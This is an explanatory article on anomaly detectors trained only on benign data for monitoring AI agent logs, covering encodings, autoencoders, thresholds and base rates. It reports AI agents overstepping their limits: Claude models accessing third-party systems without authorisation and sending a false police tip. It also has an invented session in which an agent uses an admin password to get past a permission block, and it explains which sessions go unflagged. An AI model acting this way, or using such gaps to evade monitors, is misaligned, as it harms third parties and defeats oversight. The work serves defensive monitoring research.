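# Anomaly detectors trained only on benign activity, applied to AI agent action logs: do their false-positive rates survive distribution shift?

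## What benign-only detectors are, and why they are proposed for AI agents

Intrusion detection is the monitoring of a computer system's activity for signs of attack or misuse. It uses records that the system mostly keeps already, such as network connections, logins, commands, and the requests that programs make to the operating system. There are two main approaches. Misuse detection, also known as signature detection, compares these records with descriptions of known attacks, so it catches only attacks that somebody has already described. Anomaly detection builds a model of normal activity and raises an alert when something departs far enough from it. It can in principle detect new attacks, but it will also raise alerts about harmless activity that happens to be new.

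The computer scientist Dorothy Denning gave the idea of modelling normal activity its standard form in her 1987 paper *An Intrusion-Detection Model*. She started from the hypothesis that anyone exploiting a weakness in a system has to use the system abnormally. Her model takes in audit records, each giving a subject (usually a user), an action, an object such as a file, any error, the resources used and the time. It uses these to build statistical profiles of how subjects normally behave towards objects. In one of her tests, a new observation counts as abnormal if it lies more than *d* standard deviations from the mean of the earlier ones. By Chebyshev's inequality, at most 1/*d*² of observations lie beyond that distance, or 6.25 per cent for *d* = 4, whatever the distribution, provided its variance is finite.

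The method is attractive because that limit on false alarms holds without any knowledge of attacks. However, new observations must come from the same distribution as the old ones. To allow for some change, Denning suggested that recent observations could be given more weight in the profile.

### Training on harmless activity alone

A benign-only detector is an anomaly detector trained only on activity that its operators assume is harmless. It gives each new item an anomaly score and raises an alert when the score exceeds a threshold. The operators usually set this threshold using a calibration set of benign data held out from training.

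Several kinds of model can supply the score. *CAShift* (Yu, Xie and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for detecting attacks in cloud system logs, divides the newer methods into two families. Reconstruction-based methods often use an autoencoder, a model that compresses an input and then rebuilds it. Training reduces the difference between normal logs and their rebuilt copies, called the reconstruction error. After training, a log with a large error counts as anomalous. Prediction-based methods estimate which log entry should come next and raise an alert when the actual entry was improbable. Both rest on the premise that a model fitted to normal activity will do badly on anything else.

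Supervised detection requires labelled examples of both harmless and harmful activity, and it tends to work best on attacks that resemble the labelled ones. Fully unsupervised detection requires no labels. It looks for outliers in mixed data, on the assumption that attacks are rare and look different from the rest. A benign-only detector needs no attack examples, but someone has to confirm that its training data is benign.

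Benign-only detectors are also called "one-class" or "semi-supervised", but papers use these terms inconsistently. Yu and colleagues use "semi-supervised" for methods that combine some logs labelled normal with a larger unlabelled set, and they list DeepLog, a well-known predictor that learns from normal log sequences, as unsupervised. A reader comparing results therefore has to check what data each method was trained on.

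### What an agent's log contains

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task by calling tools to read files, query databases, run commands or fill in web forms. Its action log records each call with its arguments, result and time. A session is all the actions the agent takes on one task. In the invented session below, a user has asked an agent to find out why the nightly sales report failed and to fix it.

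| Time | Tool | Arguments | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 09:14:02 | read_file | /reports/nightly.log | 212 lines |
| 09:14:09 | query_database | table: orders, limit: 50 | 50 rows |
| 09:14:31 | edit_file | /reports/build.py | 3 lines changed |
| 09:14:40 | run_command | build.py, test mode | failed: no access to table "customers" |
| 09:14:52 | read_file | /home/admin/credentials | 1 line |
| 09:15:03 | query_database | table: customers, login: admin | 48,210 rows |

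The first four calls are routine. The test then fails because the agent's account does not have permission to read the customer table. Twelve seconds later, the agent opens a file holding an administrator's password and uses the password to fetch the whole table. A signature would catch this if someone had written one for password files. A benign-only detector compares the session with earlier ones. If no earlier session includes a read from that folder or a query that returned more than a few hundred rows, the last two calls should score high.

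The log does not show whether the administrator had told the agent to use that password, and it omits the agent's reasons unless the operator also stores the model's written reasoning. The comparison also becomes outdated when the agent's work changes. Suppose that next month the company gives the agent a customer export to run, with an administrator's login for the purpose. The same two rows now appear in harmless sessions, but a detector fitted to the earlier month scores them as high as before.

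Benign shift, which security papers call normality shift, is a change in the distribution of harmless activity over time or between settings. In the cloud systems that Yu and colleagues study, it comes largely from software updates, which change the types, frequency and order of function calls in normal logs, as well as the background noise.

### Measures of error

The false-positive rate is the share of benign items that raise an alert, and recall is the share of harmful items that do. Precision is the share of alerts that come from harmful items. It depends on how common harm is as well as on the detector, so where harm is rare, false alerts can far outnumber real ones even when the false-positive rate is low.

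A detector can do well on one of these measures and badly on the others. Moon, Kim and Pyeon (2026), in *Where the Numbers Come From*, audited detectors that model a computer as a graph whose nodes are processes, files and network sockets. One of them, ThreaTrace, scored 357,173 nodes on a standard test host and raised 994 alarms. Its own list of attack nodes has 12,852 entries, and seven of the alarms were for nodes on that list. Precision was therefore 0.7 per cent, recall about 0.05 per cent and the false-positive rate about 0.29 per cent.

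ThreaTrace's evaluation nevertheless reports a precision of 0.938. The scoring rule credits detections and disregards false alarms within two steps of a labelled node in the graph, so this figure is not the share of an analyst's alarms that would have been correct. The choice of labels also matters. Moon and colleagues rescored the same 994 alarms against a much shorter list of 46 attack nodes, taken from another detector's evaluation, and nine alarms matched. On that list, recall rises to about 20 per cent, while the false-positive rate barely changes, to 0.28 per cent. Nearly all the nodes are benign on either list, so changing which few are labelled harmful hardly affects the false-positive rate. This makes the rate practical to measure on agents, where confirmed cases of harm are scarce.

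Research papers more often lead with the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a random harmful item scores above a random benign one, so 1 means perfect ranking and 0.5 means no better than chance. The AUROC does not depend on a threshold. If every score, benign and harmful, rose by the same amount from one month to the next, the AUROC would stay the same, but alerts at the old threshold would increase. Moon and colleagues make the same criticism of benchmark scores in general, since an operator cannot learn from them how often the detector will alert or whether its threshold will carry over to a longer period of observation.

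### The case for watching agents this way

The argument for benign-only detectors on agent logs starts from the fact that logs are plentiful but serious misconduct is rare. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes one of the largest published searches of agent records. It concerns cases in which Anthropic's Claude models gained unauthorised access to real third-party systems during security tests. A first scan of roughly 141,000 transcripts found three such incidents but missed a set of transcripts that also had internet access, which contained a fourth. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first stage flagged 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as severe.

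Four cases in 481 million are far too few to train a supervised detector on. The count covers only conduct of that severity, and only in transcripts that the first stage let through. Lesser misconduct is more common, though still rare. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of Anthropic's published safety assessment of its model Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the company's offline monitoring found the model getting round restrictions in fewer than 0.01 per cent of completions (single model outputs) and being clearly dishonest in fewer than 0.0002 per cent. The true rates could be higher, because the monitoring may have missed some cases.

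The first stage of Anthropic's large search was in effect a signature. It could work because the company already knew to look for unexpected internet access. Often nobody knows in advance what to look for, because agent misconduct takes many forms and there is no settled catalogue of them. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) sorts one batch of cases into four categories, and a rule written for any one of them would have missed the other three: exploiting a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting a sensitive form on a real website, working around a token or fee that guarded some data, and using link-shortening services to get past the limits of a web-fetching tool.

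The best-known case in the batch involved the sensitive form. On 18 July 2026, the model Claude Haiku 4.5 was doing an automated test that required it to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen webpages. One page was about an unsolved homicide and had a tip form run by the Philadelphia police. The model filled it in as a possible witness who recalled seeing "someone matching the description" near the scene, although the page contained no description. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the company's account that the instructions barred logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but "did not rule out form submissions".

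Anthropic found the tip in its test logs on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it, according to the dates in Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). The police learned of it only when the company told them in October. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that they then found the submission in their records, and that it had gone to spam and never reached an investigator. The practical harm was small, and Anthropic calls the real-world impact of all the cases minimal, but the police called the delay "unacceptable".

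This case shows the appeal of a detector that needs no prior description of the offence, but such a detector might not have flagged this tip. The instructions did not rule out sending a form, and doing so may have been a common step in a test made up of example tasks on webpages. The problem was the words typed and the site that received them, so a detector that scored only the sequence of tool calls would have had little evidence of it.

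The case also shows that ordinary logs can contain harmful activity. Anyone who had trained a detector in August on that test's July sessions, assuming they were harmless, would have included the false tip as an example of normal behaviour. Harmful activity in data treated as benign is called contamination. Benign-only training is possible because agents produce so many logs, but that volume also means that nobody has read most of the training data.

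Companies still want this kind of monitoring. In a survey published by the security vendor Abnormal AI, 43 per cent of respondents named AI agents as the area where their organisations would invest most in behavioural monitoring over the next two years, more than three times the share of the next answer. *Security teams want to spot unusual AI agent behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that nearly half of the respondents rated their organisations as not at all effective at establishing and maintaining a baseline of normal agent behaviour, while about two in five chose "very" or "extremely" effective. The vendor sells monitoring, so it has an interest in the first finding, and the second relies on self-assessment, but the split suggests that the hard part is deciding what counts as normal.

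### Sommer and Paxson's objection

Doubts about the method are older than AI agents. In *Outside the Closed World* (2010), the network-security researchers Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson asked why anomaly detectors based on machine learning were common in research but rare in working networks, where signature systems dominated. They argued that machine learning is good at finding things similar to those it has seen before. A spam filter has examples of both spam and ordinary mail, but an anomaly detector has examples only of normal activity and must treat everything else as suspect. That is safe only if the training data cover everything normal. Sommer and Paxson doubted that real networks ever meet this "closed world" assumption, because traffic varies enormously even over short periods.

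Errors also do more harm in security than in most successful uses of machine learning. A poor book recommendation barely hurts a shop, whereas a false alert takes up an analyst's time and a missed attack can do serious damage. An anomaly detector flags deviations without showing whether they are harmful, so the analyst has to work that out.

The point about the burden of false alerts has lost some of its force since 2010. In Anthropic's search, a model reviewed the 9.2 million flagged transcripts, more than any team of analysts could have read, and a false alert is less of a burden when a model can dismiss it than when a person must. The point about the closed world looks stronger for agents than it did for networks, because a new assignment can suddenly change what is normal. As Pogorelec explains, an agent may choose steps that nobody specified and enter systems that the person who assigned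 the task never uses, so judging its activity can require knowing what it was asked to do and whose permissions it had.

An operator can set a detector's threshold so that one benign session in a thousand raises an alert. Next month, the agent may run on a new model, with new tools and different work. The false-positive rate may then stay at one in a thousand, or it may rise, for example to one in ten.

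## How a log becomes a reconstruction error

Which of these happens depends partly on how the detector computes the score it compares with the threshold. An autoencoder takes in lists of numbers, so the operator must first encode the action log as numbers. Anything the encoding leaves out cannot affect the score.

### Encoding the log

The simplest encoding turns each session into a list with one position per tool, recording how many times the agent called that tool. Yu and colleagues describe a detector of this kind, CHIDS, whose autoencoder receives the frequency of each system call (a program's request to the operating system). Counts take little compute and always give a list of the same length, but they omit the order of the actions and everything about their arguments and results.

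One-hot encoding keeps the order of tool calls by turning a session into a sequence of lists, one for each step. If an agent has 20 tools, each list has 20 numbers, with a 1 in the position of the tool the agent called and 0 everywhere else. A tool added after the detector was trained has no position in the list, so the operator must either add one and retrain the detector or have all unknown tools share a single position.

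Arguments and results are harder to encode because there is no fixed set of possible file paths or queries. One solution is to have a language model convert each piece of text into a list of several hundred numbers, called a sentence embedding. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Yu and colleagues built an autoencoder on embeddings from the language model BERT so that its input would reflect the meaning of the system calls as well as their frequency.

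Quantities such as row counts and waiting times are already numbers, but they need scaling. Otherwise a query that returns 48,210 rows instead of 50 would outweigh any difference in the number of tool calls. A common method is to subtract each quantity's training average and divide by its standard deviation.

A log can also become a provenance graph, like those that ThreaTrace scores, in which each event is an edge between two nodes. *Kairos* (2023), a detector for such graphs, encodes the path /home/admin/clean by splitting it into /home, /home/admin and /home/admin/clean, converting each piece into numbers and adding the results. Two files in the same folder therefore start out with similar codes. This helps when a harmless file has a new name, but it also gives a password file a code similar to those of the harmless files in its folder.

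### The autoencoder

Call the encoded session *x*, a list of *n* numbers. The autoencoder's first half, the encoder, turns *x* into a shorter list *z*, called the code. Its second half, the decoder, turns *z* back into a list of *n* numbers, the copy *x̂*. Both halves are usually neural networks. Training adjusts them together to minimise the average reconstruction error, here the squared distance between *x* and *x̂*, over the benign sessions. The same error is the anomaly score:

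*s*(*x*) = ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² = (*x*₁ − *x̂*₁)² + (*x*₂ − *x̂*₂)² + … + (*x*ₙ − *x̂*ₙ)²

Some papers divide this sum by *n*, and some then take the square root. When inputs have equal length, neither step changes how sessions rank, but a threshold chosen on one scale cannot be used directly on another.

The short code in the middle is called the bottleneck. *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (2020) points out that without a restriction of this kind, the best solution would be to pass every input through unchanged. Every session, harmful or not, would then score zero. With a bottleneck, the model has to rely on regularities in the training data. For example, if sessions with many file reads also have many database queries, a single number can stand for both.

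The method therefore assumes that benign data lie close to a line, plane or curved surface with far fewer dimensions than the data themselves. A harmful session scores high only if it lies off that surface.

### A worked example

When the encoder and decoder are both linear, the best autoencoder is equivalent to principal component analysis (PCA), a statistical method that finds the directions in which data vary most. A small case can be worked out by hand.

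Suppose an agent repairs reports, and the detector counts only the files the agent reads, the queries it makes and the files it edits. The training data are seven benign sessions: (2, 2, 1), (5, 3, 2), (3, 5, 2), (6, 6, 3), (9, 7, 4), (7, 9, 4) and (10, 10, 5). Their average is *m* = (6, 6, 3). The agent makes about as many queries as reads, and half as many edits, so the sessions lie near a line through the average in the direction (2, 2, 1). PCA finds exactly this direction, which accounts for 93 per cent of the variance. Scaled to length one, it is *w* = (⅔, ⅔, ⅓).

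When the code is a single number *z*, the encoder subtracts the average *m* from the session *x* and measures how far the remainder extends along the line with direction *w*, so *z* = *w* · (*x* − *m*). The decoder starts at the average and moves that distance along the line, which gives the reconstruction *x̂* = *m* + *zw*.

An ordinary new session might have 11 reads, 9 queries and 5 edits. It differs from the average by (5, 3, 2), so *z* = ⅔ × 5 + ⅔ × 3 + ⅓ × 2 = 6. The copy is (6, 6, 3) + 6 × (⅔, ⅔, ⅓) = (10, 10, 5), and the score is 1² + 1² + 0² = 2. Four of the seven training sessions also score 2, and the other three score 0.

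An unusual session might have 3 reads, 15 queries and no edits. It differs from the average by (−3, 9, −3), so *z* = −2 + 6 − 1 = 3 and the copy is (8, 8, 4). The score is 5² + 7² + 4² = 90.

| Session | Reads, queries, edits | Code | Copy | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 11, 9, 5 | 6 | 10, 10, 5 | 2 |
| Odd | 3, 15, 0 | 3 | 8, 8, 4 | 90 |
| Agent takes the administrator's password | 2, 2, 1 | −6 | 2, 2, 1 | 0 |

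The odd session has 18 actions, well within the benign range of 5 to 25, but it scores high because its mix of actions is unusual. It may still be harmless, since a user could have asked a question that took many queries and no edits to answer.

The last row is the session from the previous section in which the agent opened a password file and copied the customer table. It contains two reads, two queries and one edit, the same counts as the smallest training session, and it scores zero. The encoding dropped the file path, the administrator's login and the 48,210 rows, which were the evidence of misconduct. A larger neural network would do no better with the same counts.

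### Variants of the autoencoder

*Kitsune* (Mirsky, Doitshman and colleagues, 2018) replaced one large autoencoder with many small ones so that a detector could run on a cheap network router. For every packet, Kitsune computes 23 statistics about recent traffic, such as the average packet size and the packet rate, over each of five time windows from 100 milliseconds to one minute, giving 115 numbers. It groups statistics that tend to rise and fall together, with at most seven in a group, and gives each group to its own autoencoder. The errors of these small autoencoders go into a final autoencoder, whose own error is the anomaly score.

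This last step makes Kitsune's score depend on how unusual the pattern of errors is. If one group of statistics is always noisy, its autoencoder makes large errors in training too, and the final autoencoder can reproduce them. In principle, even an unusually small error in one group could raise the score. In Mirsky and colleagues' experiments, Kitsune handled packets up to five times faster than a single autoencoder, and it ran on a Raspberry Pi, a small low-cost computer.

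In a variational autoencoder (VAE), the encoder turns each input into a probability distribution over codes, with a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each number in the code. During training, the model draws a random code from this distribution and rebuilds the input from it. The training loss is the reconstruction error plus a Kullback–Leibler (KL) term, which measures how far the distribution is from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. For one number in the code, the KL term is ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²). It is zero when μ = 0 and σ = 1, and 4.5 when μ = 3 and σ = 1.

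The KL term keeps the codes of benign sessions near zero. A session whose code is far from zero has a large KL term even if the decoder reconstructs the session perfectly, but this helps detection only if the operator includes that term in the score. *A Unifying Review* gives the VAE's score as the likelihood of the input given its code, which leaves out the KL term, so the term affects only training.

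The encoder in a recurrent autoencoder reads the steps of a session in order and updates a list of numbers after each one. The decoder then tries to reproduce the whole sequence from the final list, called the code. The score can therefore reflect an unfamiliar order of familiar steps, which step counts don't record.

### Predicting the next event

Other detectors learn to predict benign sequences rather than reconstruct them. *DeepLog* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2017) splits each log entry into a fixed message, called the log key, and its variable values. The entry "Took 10 seconds to build instance" becomes the key "Took * seconds to build instance" and the value 10. A recurrent neural network takes the last few keys and assigns a probability to each possible next key.

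With tool names as keys and a history of three steps, the key model would check three steps in the password session: the command that followed a read, a query and an edit; the read that followed the query, the edit and the command; and the query that followed the edit, the command and that read. An agent that repairs reports probably follows each of these patterns often, so the model would be unlikely to flag the session.

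DeepLog accepts a key if it is among the *g* most probable ones, whatever its probability. Suppose *g* is 2. If the probabilities are 0.94, 0.05 and 0.01, DeepLog accepts the key with probability 0.05. If they are 0.40, 0.35, 0.20 and 0.05, it flags the key with probability 0.20. False alarms may therefore be more common at points where benign work can continue in many ways.

DeepLog also trains a separate model for each key to predict an entry's values, including the time since the previous entry. It scores the values by the squared difference between prediction and observation. This model could catch the password session. If benign queries returned 50 rows on average and the standard deviation was 20, then 48,210 rows would be about 2,400 standard deviations above the average, and the squared error would be in the millions.

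Kairos predicts the type of each event in a provenance graph. When an event occurs between two nodes, the encoder summarises the recent history of those nodes and their neighbours, leaving out the event itself. The decoder then assigns a probability to each of nine event types, such as read, write, execute and send. The error is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability assigned to the type that occurred. The error is about 0.1 when *p* is 0.9 and 4.6 when *p* is 0.01.

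The Kairos paper calls this quantity a reconstruction error, although the model predicts only the event's type. *PROVEX* (2025), which adds explanations to Kairos's output, also calls it "surprise", which is more accurate. Reading a password file may have a low surprise score because reading is common for any file.

Kairos therefore also checks whether a node is rare. It computes ln(*N*/(*N*ᵥ + 1)), where *N* is the number of time windows in the benign record and *N*ᵥ is the number in which the node appears. With 1,000 windows, a file that has never appeared gets 6.9 and one that appeared in 499 windows gets 0.7. Kairos treats a node as suspicious only if it is rare and takes part in an event with a large error. A new file gets the maximum rarity value whether or not it is harmful.

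### Measuring distance to a boundary or a centre

One-class methods learn a region that holds most benign data, without copying or predicting items. A one-class support vector machine (SVM) maps benign data into a new space and finds the flat boundary that separates most of them from the origin by the widest margin. Support vector data description (SVDD) finds the smallest sphere that encloses most of them. In both, a parameter ν caps the share of training items that may fall outside. Deep SVDD uses a neural network φ to do the mapping and trains it to bring benign items close to a centre *c*. Its score is ‖φ(*x*) − *c*‖², which *One-Class Intrusion Detection with Dynamic Graphs* (2025) applies to intrusion detection. According to *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), developers find *c* by training an autoencoder on benign data and averaging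 its codes, then discard the decoder. They also have to prevent the network from sending every input to *c*, which would make the training loss zero and the detector useless. *Restricted Generative Projection for One-Class Classification and Anomaly Detection* (2023) points out that even a well-trained sphere can have large regions that contain no benign data. A harmful item that lands in one of these regions near the centre gets a low score.

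### Why the error is not a probability

A reconstruction error is a distance with no upper limit. Its size depends on how many numbers the encoding contains and how the operator scaled them. In the worked example, the odd session scores 90, which is 45 times the ordinary session's score, but this does not make it 45 times as likely to be harmful. *A Unifying Review* observes that most reconstruction methods have no probabilistic basis. They flag an item only because it differs from its copy.

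PCA is a partial exception, because it also follows from a probability model in which benign data consist of a normally distributed code plus random noise. But in that model, a session is less probable the farther it is from the line, and also the farther it is from the average along the line. The reconstruction error measures only the first distance.

DeepLog and Kairos estimate the probability of an event given what came before it, using a model of benign activity. This is not the probability that the event is harmful, which also depends on how often the event occurs in harmful sessions and how common those sessions are.

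### Anomalies that rebuild well

If the agent in the worked example reads 200 files, makes 200 queries and edits 100 files, its activity is 20 times that of the largest training session. Yet the counts still have the proportions 2:2:1, so the session lies on the line and its score is zero. Denning's 1987 test would flag it, because 200 reads is more than 60 standard deviations above the average.

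Bouman and Heskes (2025), in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable*, prove that every fully trained linear autoencoder has this weakness. They start from a benign point at the edge of the training data, project it onto the surface of points that the autoencoder reconstructs perfectly, and move it outwards along that surface. The reconstruction error stays at zero while the point's distance from every training point grows without limit.

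Non-linear networks can fail in the same way. Many use the ReLU activation function, which outputs zero for negative inputs and leaves positive inputs unchanged. Bouman and Heskes argue that the same units stay active beyond the edge of the training data, so the network behaves linearly there. In their experiments on artificial two-dimensional data, ReLU autoencoders reconstructed some areas far outside the training data almost perfectly. Autoencoders with sigmoid functions, which level off for large inputs, avoided this but could give low errors in the empty space between two clusters of benign points.

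Bouman and Heskes also trained an autoencoder on images of the handwritten digits 4, 5 and 7. They then searched away from the training data for a code that decoded to an image with a low reconstruction error. The image they found did not resemble any of the three digits, but its error was 0.014. The lowest error for any training image was 8.47, so the detector ranked this image as more normal than everything it had trained on. The bottleneck had only two numbers, so the network could not simply have been copying its inputs.

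Bouman and Heskes had to search for these failures and did not find them in every case. The failures depended on the choice of digits and on the random seed, and some disappeared after one round of training and returned after the next. The experiments show that such failures occur, but not how often real attacks would go undetected because of them. An operator with only benign data cannot easily tell whether a particular detector has this problem. Bouman and Heskes recommend searching for anomalies with low reconstruction errors before using a detector.

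Contamination of the training data is a simpler cause of low errors on anomalies. Bouman and Heskes cite several studies in which autoencoders readily reconstructed anomalies they had been trained on.

### Benign sessions that rebuild badly

The opposite failure causes false alarms and can happen even when the agent's work has not changed. Bilot, Jiang and Pasquier (2026) report in *PIDSMAKER*, a software framework for comparing detectors on provenance graphs, that these detectors often give high scores to rare but acceptable events, such as software updates and administrator maintenance. A model that minimises its average error gains little from learning a task that occurs once in 10,000 sessions. Public test data seldom label such events separately, so researchers cannot easily measure how many false alarms they cause.

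Long sessions also tend to have higher reconstruction error, because a recurrent autoencoder compresses a session of 100 steps into the same number of values as a session of five and so must lose more detail. Advani (2026) gives this limit as the reason that *Trajectory Guard*, a recurrent autoencoder for agent logs, reconstructs long valid sessions poorly. Random session identifiers and file checksums have no pattern to compress, so including them in the encoding adds error to every session, whatever its length.

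Bilot and colleagues attribute part of the difficulty to training, which rewards a model for predicting or rebuilding properties of the graph, while the operator wants to find attacks. Whether the learned features happen to separate attacks from benign activity varies between training runs on the same data. The scores of a single trained model are therefore weak evidence about a method, so Bilot and colleagues recommend repeating each experiment several times.

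### From steps to sessions

A detector that scores each step separately must combine those scores into one for the session. Averaging them can hide a single bad step. Suppose each routine step has an error of 1 and a harmful step has an error of 20. With one harmful step, the average is 2.9 in a session of 10 steps but only 1.38 in a session of 50. A harmless session whose steps all had an error of 1.5 would rank as more anomalous than the harmful 50-step session. Averaging the encoded steps before scoring them has a similar effect, as Advani found with sentence embeddings.

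Taking the largest error in the session avoids this dilution, but it tends to give longer benign sessions higher scores. If each benign step has a one in a thousand chance of exceeding some value, independently of the others, a 10-step session has a 1 per cent chance of containing at least one such step, and a 200-step session has an 18 per cent chance. Summing the errors also raises the scores of longer sessions, because each step adds to the total.

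As a compromise, Kairos divides the record into time windows and averages only the errors more than 1.5 standard deviations above their window's mean. If the 50-step session above were one window, the cut-off would be about 5.4. Only the harmful step would exceed it, so the score would be 20. In a harmless window, the rule averages only the few most unusual events.

To catch slow attacks, Kairos then links windows that share a suspicious node and multiplies their scores, so three linked windows that each score 4 get a combined score of 64. This assumes that the steps of an attack are connected over a long time, while unusual harmless events are mostly isolated. That assumption may hold less well for an AI agent, which can spend hours on one legitimate but unusual task and return to the same new files throughout.

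## Setting the threshold and counting false alarms

The operator of a benign-only detector has to set the threshold from benign scores alone, without labelled attacks to show which value best separates attacks from harmless activity. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) observes that, with standard methods, operators typically don't know what false-alarm rate a threshold will produce until the system is running. A calibration set makes the rate predictable, provided that later benign data resemble the calibration data.

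### Quantiles and the maximum score

Operators usually set the threshold at a quantile of the calibration sessions' scores, so that only a chosen share of the sessions score above it. With 10,000 calibration sessions and a target false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent, about ten sessions score above the threshold.

Detectors set their thresholds at widely different quantiles. *CANet* (2019), an autoencoder for the network that links a car's electronic parts, uses the 99.99th percentile of the errors on normal validation data. Moon and colleagues found that the released code of NodLink, a detector for provenance graphs, uses the 80th percentile of its benign training scores, so a fifth of the training items lie above the threshold. Basing a threshold on training scores is also risky because the model has been trained to reconstruct those items, so it tends to reconstruct new benign items less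 well and give them higher scores.

Another common threshold is the highest benign score in the calibration set. Guerra, Chapuis and colleagues (2026) use it in their main comparison of detectors in *How Benchmarks and Evaluation Protocols Shape Conclusions in Provenance-Based Intrusion Detection*. This threshold would have raised no false alarms on the calibration data, but how strict it is depends on how much calibration data there was.

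Suppose the threshold is the highest of *N* benign calibration scores, and one new benign item arrives. Assume that no two of the *N* + 1 scores are equal and that they are exchangeable, which means that every order in which they could have arrived is equally probable. Independent draws from one unchanging distribution are exchangeable. Under these assumptions, each score is equally likely to be the highest, so the new item exceeds the threshold with probability 1/(*N* + 1). If *N*_test benign items arrive, the expected number of false alarms is *N*_test/(*N* + 1), even though the false alarms are not independent of one another, because expected values always add.

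When an operator sets the threshold at the highest calibration score, the number of calibration scores determines the average false-positive rate, however good or bad the detector is. The rate averages 1 per cent with 99 scores and 0.01 per cent with 9,999.

Moon and colleagues demonstrated this on CADETS, a host in a public set of attack recordings. They kept one trained model and its test scores fixed and changed only the amount of validation data used to set the threshold. With the full validation day of 111,331 nodes, the model produced two false positives. They then drew 100 random samples of 500 nodes from the same day and used the maximum score in each as the threshold. The median number of false positives rose to 464, and the middle half of the samples gave between 203 and 869.

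The formula predicts an increase of about this size. The test data contained 281,585 nodes, nearly all benign, so the expected number of false positives is 281,585/111,332, or about 2.5, with the full day and 281,585/501, or about 562, with a sample of 500. The median for samples of 500 should be lower than this average, because a few samples miss all the high-scoring nodes and produce very many alarms. Under exchangeability, the median should be about 390, and the middle half of samples should produce between about 160 and 780 false positives. The observed counts are somewhat higher, but sample size accounts for most of the increase. This was one model on one host, so it illustrates the mechanism but doesn't show how often operators encounter it.

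Contamination is also more dangerous under the maximum rule than under a quantile rule. If one harmful session with a high score gets into the calibration set, its score becomes the threshold, and the detector misses every harmful session that scores lower. Under a quantile rule with 10,000 sessions, the same mistake moves the threshold by about one place in the ranking.

### Conformal p-values

Conformal methods turn the ranking argument into a general rule. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, compare each new score with *n* calibration scores. When high scores are the suspicious ones, the p-value is

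*p* = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as high as the new one) / (*n* + 1)

If four of 999 calibration sessions score at least as high as a new session, its p-value is 5/1,000, or 0.005. The detector raises an alert when *p* is at most a chosen level α. If the new session is benign and exchangeable with the calibration sessions, its score is equally likely to take any place in the ranking, so the probability of an alert is at most α.

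A session that scores higher than the whole calibration set gets the smallest possible p-value, 1/(*n* + 1). The maximum rule is therefore the conformal rule with α = 1/(*n* + 1). An operator who wants a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent needs at least 999 calibration items, because with fewer, no score could produce an alert at that level.

*SwarmReconGuard* (Tavakkoli, Mohsenzadegan and Kyamakya, 2026) used this rule for detectors that look for groups of automated clients jointly probing a web service. With 299 benign request streams for calibration and a target false-positive rate of 1 per cent, the threshold was the third-highest calibration score. A new benign stream exceeds that threshold only if its score ranks among the top three of 300, which has a probability of 1 per cent.

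The guarantee covers only false alarms. A detector that gave every session a random score would satisfy it while catching almost nothing. The guarantee also lapses when benign activity changes, because new sessions are then no longer exchangeable with old ones. Researchers have developed conformal methods for changing data, but the basic rule sets no limit on how far the false-positive rate can rise.

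Even without distribution shift, the guarantee is an average over all the calibration sets an operator might have collected. Bates and colleagues point out that this is of little help to an operator who has only one set, which may be an unlucky one. Suppose that many operators each set the threshold at the highest of 999 independent benign scores, aiming for a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent. About 13.5 per cent of them will have a true rate above 0.2 per cent, and 5 per cent will have one above 0.3 per cent. If they instead use the tenth-highest of 9,999 scores, the target is the same, but only about 0.5 per cent of them will exceed 0.2 per cent.

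Bates and colleagues offer stricter p-values that are valid for a chosen share of operators, such as 90 per cent, instead of on average. With these p-values, the detector may miss more outliers.

Sharing one calibration set also makes the p-values of different items depend on each other. If the calibration scores happen to be low, every later item looks more unusual than it should, as *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) illustrates. This matters when an operator pools many p-values to test whether a batch contains anything abnormal, because Fisher's combination test, a standard way of pooling them, assumes they are independent. Bates and colleagues show that when the batch is three times as large as the calibration set, a test meant to give false alarms 5 per cent of the time gives them 20.5 per cent of the time. By their formula, the distortion is negligible for a batch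 of 200 actions and a calibration set of 10,000, but it would be serious for a batch containing a whole day's actions.

### The base-rate problem

A detector with a low, correctly calibrated false-positive rate can still produce mostly false alerts. If a company's agents take a million actions a day, of which 20 are harmful, a detector with 90 per cent recall and a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent would catch 18 of the harmful actions and flag about 1,000 of the 999,980 benign ones. Its precision would be 18/1,018, or just under 2 per cent.

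In general, if π is the share of items that are harmful,

precision = π × recall / (π × recall + (1 − π) × false-positive rate)

When π is 0.00002, precision depends mainly on the false-positive rate. Raising recall from 90 to 100 per cent adds two true alerts a day and leaves precision at about 2 per cent. The table shows what happens if the false-positive rate changes and recall stays at 90 per cent. This assumption is optimistic because a stricter threshold normally lowers recall.

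| False-positive rate | False alerts a day | True alerts a day | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 18 | 0.2% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 18 | 1.8% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 18 | 15% |
| 0.001% | 10 | 18 | 64% |

In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Stefan Axelsson imagined a site with a few dozen users that each day produced a million audit records and suffered two intrusions, each leaving traces in ten records. He counted every ten records as one event, for a total of 100,000 events a day. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent, the security officer would get 100 false alarms a day and at most two true ones. Axelsson concluded that the rate had to be about one in 100,000. At that rate, a detector that caught 70 per cent of intrusions would be right in about 58 per cent of its alarms.

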